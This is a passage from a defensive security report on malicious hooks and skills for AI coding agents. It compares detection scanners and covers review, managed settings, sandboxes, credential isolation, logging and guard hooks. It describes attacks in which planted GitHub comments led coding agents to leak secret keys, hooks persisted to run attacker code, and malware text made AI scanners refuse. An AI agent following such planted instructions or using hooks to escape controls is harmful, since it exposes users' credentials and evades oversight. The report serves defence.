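| Cisco, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 92.7% | 36.6% | 9 | 3,660 |
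| AI-Infra-Guard | Guo and colleagues | 86.6% | 15.5% | 9 | 1,550 |
| Cisco, rules only | Guo and colleagues | 35.6% | 9.6% | 4 | 960 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Guo and colleagues | 28.7% | 2.1% | 3 | 200 |
| VirusTotal | Guo and colleagues | 21.6% | 0.1% | 2 | 10 |
| Cisco, default settings | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91.3% | 55.0% | 9 | 5,490 |
| Static rules, sandbox run and language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85.0% | 8.3% | 8 or 9 | 830 |

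None of these scanners catches most attacks with few false alarms. Guo and colleagues explain that scanners with a language model read the instructions and scripts together and infer what the author intended. This approach finds more attacks, but it also flags legitimate skills that install helpers or ask for an access token. Scanners that look for fixed signs of malware rarely raise false alarms but miss most attacks. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, found the same trade-off and cautions against comparing its results directly with those from tests that use full packages or run the code.

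Two tests of Cisco's scanner without a language model show why that caution is sensible. The scanner had a recall of 35.6% and a false-alarm rate of 9.6% in one test, and a recall of 91.3% and a false-alarm rate of 55.0% in the other. The tests used different samples, and Truong-Le and colleagues turned alert counts into verdicts with a threshold they had chosen on a separate set of skills. A vendor that quotes a recall of 90% should be able to state the samples, the threshold and the number of false alarms.

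Samples from real attacks aren't necessarily a better test of a scanner, because it can score well on them by recognising a past campaign. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues found in public catalogues, 81% came from two accounts, and most contained instructions for the agent or user to install a fake prerequisite. On these skills alone, VirusTotal's recall was 66 percentage points higher than on the whole benchmark, and it moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

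Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that the strongest detector collapses on attacks written as instructions, but in their detailed results Sentry caught 97.6% of those attacks. Other detectors do have this weakness; AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of those in instructions.

The results on code are more relevant to hooks because a skill's code can install one, but they are still indirect. In one skill that Guo and colleagues collected, the setup script added a session-start hook to Claude Code's project settings. The hook fetched and ran the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. They don't report recall for hooks separately, so a buyer can't get that figure from the benchmark.

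Running each skill improved detection the most in the test by Truong-Le and colleagues. They had an agent try each skill in a sandbox that prevented harmful actions and recorded what the skill attempted. A language model then judged the evidence. With the skill's text alone, the system scored 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. Adding the sandbox records raised the score to 0.85, and adding static findings raised it to 0.89. The full system and Cisco's scanner with a language model each caught 68 of 80 malicious skills, but the full system flagged only 5 benign skills, while Cisco's scanner flagged 40.

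The test had only 60 benign skills, so the false-alarm rate of 8.3% is uncertain. Truong-Le and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may try different actions on each run, and that a run without malicious behaviour doesn't prove a skill benign. A hook that waits for a particular event or date could stay inactive in the sandbox. The researchers didn't separate the effect of their design from that of the language model they used, so the comparison with Cisco's scanner doesn't explain why one system did better on these samples.

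Scanners also produce different results from one another. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on 27,111 skills from one catalogue. Only 33 skills were flagged by all five, and another 168 by exactly four. A company that blocks every skill flagged by any scanner will block many harmless ones. Requiring all five to flag a skill would leave the company with almost no alerts and probably very little protection.

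False alarms are already a problem in real marketplaces. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined a rule-based scanner's alerts on marketplace skills and estimated that at most 1.1% were correct. The scanner wrongly flagged a routine text-search function as code injection and example passwords in documentation as leaked passwords. That share of correct alerts is close to the one in 170 for the invented company above.

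### What to send to a person

A scanner alert is a good reason to hold an update until someone has read it, and so is a new hook, even if the scanner finds nothing. Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the cases they missed, and call for an explicit review of hooks at installation and at every update.

One workable rule is to have a person review every update that adds or changes a hook, or changes any file a hook runs, whatever the scanner reports. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 updates meet this rule. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, and they would include every malicious update that relies on a new or altered hook. To find these updates, the team would need to compare the old and new versions of the files that actually arrived on a machine, because of flaws like Plugin4Shell.

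A scanner can also return no verdict. Tenable found malware that contained text about weapons, apparently placed there so that an AI-based scanner would refuse to analyse the file. Some review pipelines may treat a refusal as if the scanner had raised no alert. Tenable advises teams to treat a refusal as suspicious and pass the file to a check that doesn't use a language model. The same goes for a scan that crashes or times out.

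None of these studies measured how many malicious hooks a human reader would catch. The closest evidence comes from the sample labeling in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, where two researchers independently read and ran skills that no static check had flagged, to confirm that they were benign. They disagreed about 12 skills and replaced them to assemble a set of 150. These were specialists with time to run the code, so a colleague quickly approving a pull request will presumably do worse. A second reader is worth the extra time for a hook that runs at session start or approves actions on the user's behalf.

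## Limiting what a hook can do after review has missed it

A malicious hook that gets past both the scanner and the second reader can use anything the developer's account can access, unless another control stops or confines it. Some of the best-known controls do neither, because they apply only to the model's tool calls. The table shows what each control covers in Claude Code.

| Control | A hook's own process | The model's tool calls |
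| - | - | - |
| Managed settings that allow only the organisation's hooks | Yes, other hooks don't start | No |
| Built-in sandbox, with its network and credential rules | No | Shell commands only |
| Container, virtual machine or sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes |
| Firewall around that container | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials kept outside the agent's environment | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | They record that it ran, not what it did | They record each call |
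| A guard hook before tool calls | No | Those that its filter matches |

### Allow only the organisation's hooks

Claude Code has a managed setting that, according to Anthropic, blocks hooks from user, project and local settings and from plugins, except plugins that administrators have switched on for everyone. It also stops lower-level settings from supplying a few other commands, such as the one that draws the status line. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, which offers ready-made policies for Claude Code and Codex, notes that hooks registered through the SDK still load. An internal application's callbacks therefore need their own review.

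The setting doesn't cover the other items in the reviewer's inventory. A VS Code task or an install script can start the same program, and MCP servers are locked separately. Anthropic's *managed settings* states that these policies apply only to Claude Code.

Administrators should check that the policy is in force on each machine. It can come from Anthropic's servers, device-management software or a file. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked source that delivers any policy and ignores the others without warning. If one administrator blocks hooks through a file and a colleague later sends an unrelated policy from the server, the block could stop working, because it isn't among the exceptions to this rule that Anthropic lists. Claude Code's status command shows which source it used and which it skipped.

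If Claude Code can't parse the policy file, it refuses to start. But if the operating system denies access to the file and no other administrator policy is present, every session starts without the policy. A developer with administrator rights can also edit the file, so companies redeploy it on a schedule. An interactive session doesn't apply a new or changed managed hook from Anthropic's servers until the developer accepts a dialog, so an urgent protective hook may start late.

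### Put the whole agent inside the boundary

Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to restrict the shell commands the model runs. It is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. Anthropic says hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox "with your full access".

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares six ways to isolate Claude Code. The built-in sandbox is the only one that leaves hooks outside, and the only one that Claude Code can enforce by itself. A company can therefore accurately report that all its developers work in a mandatory sandbox even though every hook runs outside it. To require one of the other five, the company needs device management or a list of permitted software.

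Claude Code's built-in sandbox can still keep some hooks out of the settings. Commands in the sandbox can't write to Claude Code's settings files, VS Code's project folder or Git's hooks. If the agent installs a malicious package in the sandbox, the package's install script can't add a hook to Claude Code's settings. The sandbox doesn't protect a developer who installs the same package from an ordinary terminal. Anthropic's list of protected files also doesn't include the project settings of Cursor or Gemini CLI.

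To confine hooks without a container, developers can run all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which uses the same operating-system features but is still a research preview. The session needs to write to Claude Code's configuration folder, and a hook that can write there can add a second hook that runs unconfined the next time someone starts Claude Code outside the runtime. Anthropic advises users to block writes to the configuration files inside that folder. On Linux, the runtime fixes its built-in list of blocked files at launch, so the list doesn't cover files in a repository that the agent clones later.

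A container or virtual machine encloses the agent, its hooks and its MCP servers together. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation because it has its own operating-system kernel. Anthropic publishes an example development container whose firewall blocks every connection the team hasn't approved. Teams can copy it into their repositories, but Claude Code doesn't prevent developers from working outside the container.

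### Restrict connections and credentials

The built-in sandbox limits the model's shell commands to a list of approved domains, which starts empty. Hooks run outside the sandbox, so this list doesn't restrict them. For hooks that send the event's data to a web address, Claude Code has a second list of allowed addresses, which applies even to managed hooks. It doesn't cover hooks that run a local command, and these can open their own connections. To restrict them, a team needs a firewall around the container or on the company's network. Some evidence suggests this helps, since Li and colleagues partly attributed the low success of remote-control attacks to network rules.

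An approved destination can still receive stolen data. Anthropic warns against allowing broad domains such as github.com, where an attacker can have an account. Its proxy also allows or blocks connections based on the server name a program requests and, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A program may therefore be able to request an approved name and reach a different server.

The credential rules have the same gap as the network rules. An administrator can hide a key from sandboxed commands or show them a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in requests to approved servers. A hook outside the sandbox can still read the real key. Claude Code has a separate option that removes credentials from the environment of every program it starts, sandboxed or not. That should include hooks, but a hook could still open a file that contains a key.

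Keeping the key out of the agent's environment is safer. Anthropic does this in its cloud sessions, where a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and the session gets a more limited credential. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy checks that a push goes to the configured branch before attaching the real token. A malicious hook in such a session could push bad code to that branch, but it couldn't copy the token and use it elsewhere.

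Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen copy. The temporary publishing tokens that Red Hat recommends also work for only one repository and one workflow. A short lifetime helps less while the malicious hook is still in place, because a session-start hook can keep collecting new tokens. Until the hook is removed, the limit on what each token can do still protects the team.

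### Log every hook run

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes the records that Claude Code can send to a company's own log server. At the start of each session, Claude Code sends one record for each configured hook, with its event, its type and the settings level or plugin that supplied it. It sends more records when hooks start and finish, including how many succeeded, failed or blocked an action.

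By default, these records don't include the hook's command. Claude Code adds the full definition only if the administrator turns on two more options, one of which is in beta. It also replaces the names of most third-party plugins with a general label. An administrator can therefore see that a project has gained a session-start hook, but has to open the repository to find out what the hook does.

A user sees nothing when a hook approves a tool call, but the logs show that a hook made the decision. If the company also logs tool call details, it can compare the arguments recorded with the decision to those recorded with the result. A difference may mean that a hook rewrote the call.

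Each record of a hook run also shows whether only managed hooks were allowed at the time, so an administrator can search for machines where the policy isn't working. Logging is off by default. Administrators should both enable it and choose the destination in managed settings, because a developer's own settings can otherwise turn off the export.

### Hooks as guards

Teams can also use a hook as a guard, which checks each tool call before it runs and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's hooks reference includes a guard against deleting whole folders. When the model proposes a shell command, the harness checks whether the command includes a deletion and, if so, runs the guard's script. If the script finds that the command would delete a whole folder, it denies the call. Otherwise the call goes through the usual permission checks. Guards in settings files and plugins also check the calls that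 subagents make.

Anthropic's sample script searches the command for a fixed piece of text, so it would miss the same deletion written another way. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) presents a guard from a research group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden that largely avoids this problem. It blocks commands that download a script and feed it straight to a shell, leaving no chance to read it first. Developers have long known this is risky, but an agent may do it when following a project's README file.

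The KTH guard passes each proposed command to Semgrep, the code-analysis tool that Li and colleagues used as a scanner. Semgrep parses the command and checks whether a download program's output goes to a shell, so the match doesn't depend on the web address, the options or the line breaks.

In the group's test, the guard blocked five dangerous commands and allowed two harmless ones. This shows that the rule works as written, but not how well it handles unfamiliar commands, because all five dangerous commands were forms it was meant to match. Two harmless commands are also too few to tell much about false alarms. Monperrus acknowledges that an agent can still download a script in one step and run it in the next. Downloading the script first leaves a file that someone could inspect, but Monperrus says this isn't a security guarantee.

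The published script can also fail without anyone noticing. It uses a helper program to extract the command from the harness's data. If that program is missing, the script finds no command to check and lets every call through. A team that installs a guard should test it on each type of machine by running a command it ought to block.

### One guard for several agents

In *When the Guardrails Slip*, Apostolopoulos (2026) argues that companies should put one set of guard rules in front of all their coding agents. Apostolopoulos writes for Endor Labs, which sells security products and is building one that does this. Apostolopoulos bases the argument on three disclosures from spring 2026 and says that a vendor's own protection failed in each.

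The first was a chain of flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker run commands and steal credentials. In the second, researchers planted instructions in GitHub comments, which led Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot to reveal secret keys. The keys left through GitHub, so a firewall that allowed GitHub wouldn't have stopped them. In the third, Claude Code stopped applying users' deny rules when a command had more than 50 parts. Anthropic's engineers had set that limit because checking very long commands froze the interface.

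Apostolopoulos reasons that guards would have caught an important step in each case, but doesn't report testing this. The argument is strongest for the GitHub comments, because the model had to propose each action and a guard could have refused to let it read the keys or post them. It is weaker for the first case, because an attacker who can already run commands can change the agent's settings without a tool call, and a guard on tool calls wouldn't catch the change. Claude Code has an event for changes to configuration files, but it fires only during a session. In the third case, the guard would have received the whole long command and would have had to parse it correctly itself.

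### The dispute over guards

Anyone who can add a malicious hook to the project settings can also remove a guard there in the same commit. Moving the guard to managed settings solves most of this problem, because lower-level settings can't remove or disable a managed hook. Someone with administrator rights on the machine can still remove or disable it.

A harder objection to answer is that a guard checks only the events that the harness reports. A malicious hook's command isn't a tool call, so the guard never receives it. Even Anthropic's security plugin, which relies entirely on hooks, has this kind of gap. It reviews commits that Claude makes through its shell tool, but not those that developers make in their own terminals. Anthropic adds that the plugin never blocks a commit and that it silently skips two of its three checks outside a Git repository.

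Defenders of guards accept these limits. Apostolopoulos says that guards can't stop an attack that runs before the agent loads its hooks, and probably can't stop an attacker who already controls the agent's process. They were never meant to replace a sandbox. Their advantages are that several agents support them and that they take little effort to install. Each needs a settings file and a script, and Monperrus expects the setup to take minutes.

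Those advantages are real, although Apostolopoulos goes too far in saying that the same rules transfer unchanged between agents. Agents differ in how they apply filters and what they let a hook do, so a company can share its policy but has to test the guard on each agent. A guard is worth having against a model that makes a mistake or follows planted instructions, because the model has to propose an action before it runs. Protecting against a malicious hook requires a control that covers the hook's own process.

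### One hook in three set-ups

Suppose the developers of the library's room-booking website approve a session-start hook that prints the project's conventions, and the reviewer misses that its script also searches for access keys and sends them to an outside server. The table compares what the hook could reach on an ordinary laptop, in a container and under managed settings. The container holds the project and no credentials except a separate key for the model, and its firewall allows connections to only a few servers. The managed settings allow only the organisation's hooks.

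| | Ordinary laptop | Container without credentials | Managed settings |
| - | - | - | - |
| Does the hook run in Claude Code? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What can it read? | Any file the developer can open, including saved keys, other projects and old conversations | The project, the container's conversations and the model key | Nothing |
| What can it change? | Any of the developer's files, including agent settings for every project | The project and the rest of the container | Nothing |
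| Which servers can it contact? | Any that the library's network allows | Those on the firewall's list | None |

Turning on Claude Code's built-in sandbox wouldn't change the laptop column, because the hook would run outside the sandbox. Red Hat warns that a compromised session-start hook on such a machine can also install packages and make itself persistent.

The container protects the developer's other work but not the project. The hook could alter a test or a settings file that would later run on the laptop, so the developer should read the session's changes before running the project there.

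Managed settings work best in this example, but only in Claude Code. Cursor imports Claude Code hooks by default, so a colleague who opens and trusts the same repository in Cursor would still run this hook. A team that uses both agents needs to turn off that import or remove the hook from the repository.

### What these controls cost

Allowing only managed hooks disables useful hooks along with malicious ones. The library's developers immediately lose their formatting hook, and any team that relies on a plugin's protective hook loses it too. An administrator then has to review each hook a team wants back. In a large company, that could mean a long queue of requests from teams whose code the administrator doesn't know.

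Anthropic rates the effort of setting up isolation as low for the sandbox runtime, medium for a development container and high for a virtual machine. Its cloud sessions need no set-up, but they require a subscription and usually a connected GitHub account. If a company configures Claude Code not to start without the built-in sandbox, developers on native Windows can't use it until they move to a supported environment.

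In the built-in sandbox, Docker fails, most database drivers can't connect, and on macOS Git can't reach a server over SSH. The usual fix is to exempt the tool, which then runs with the developer's full access. Exempting a script in the project is especially risky, because the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. An administrator can make Claude Code ignore exemptions that come with a repository, but developers can still add their own.

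Such exceptions build up because people add them to finish a task and forget to remove them. Each one should have an owner, a reason and an end date. Anthropic suggests trying a narrower change first, such as giving the tool access to one more folder or server, so that the tool stays in the sandbox.

A company can reduce the disruption by turning on hook logs a few weeks before it blocks any hooks. The session-start records show how many hooks come from projects, plugins and personal settings. Administrators can then ask teams about them, review the useful ones and move those into managed settings before the block takes effect.
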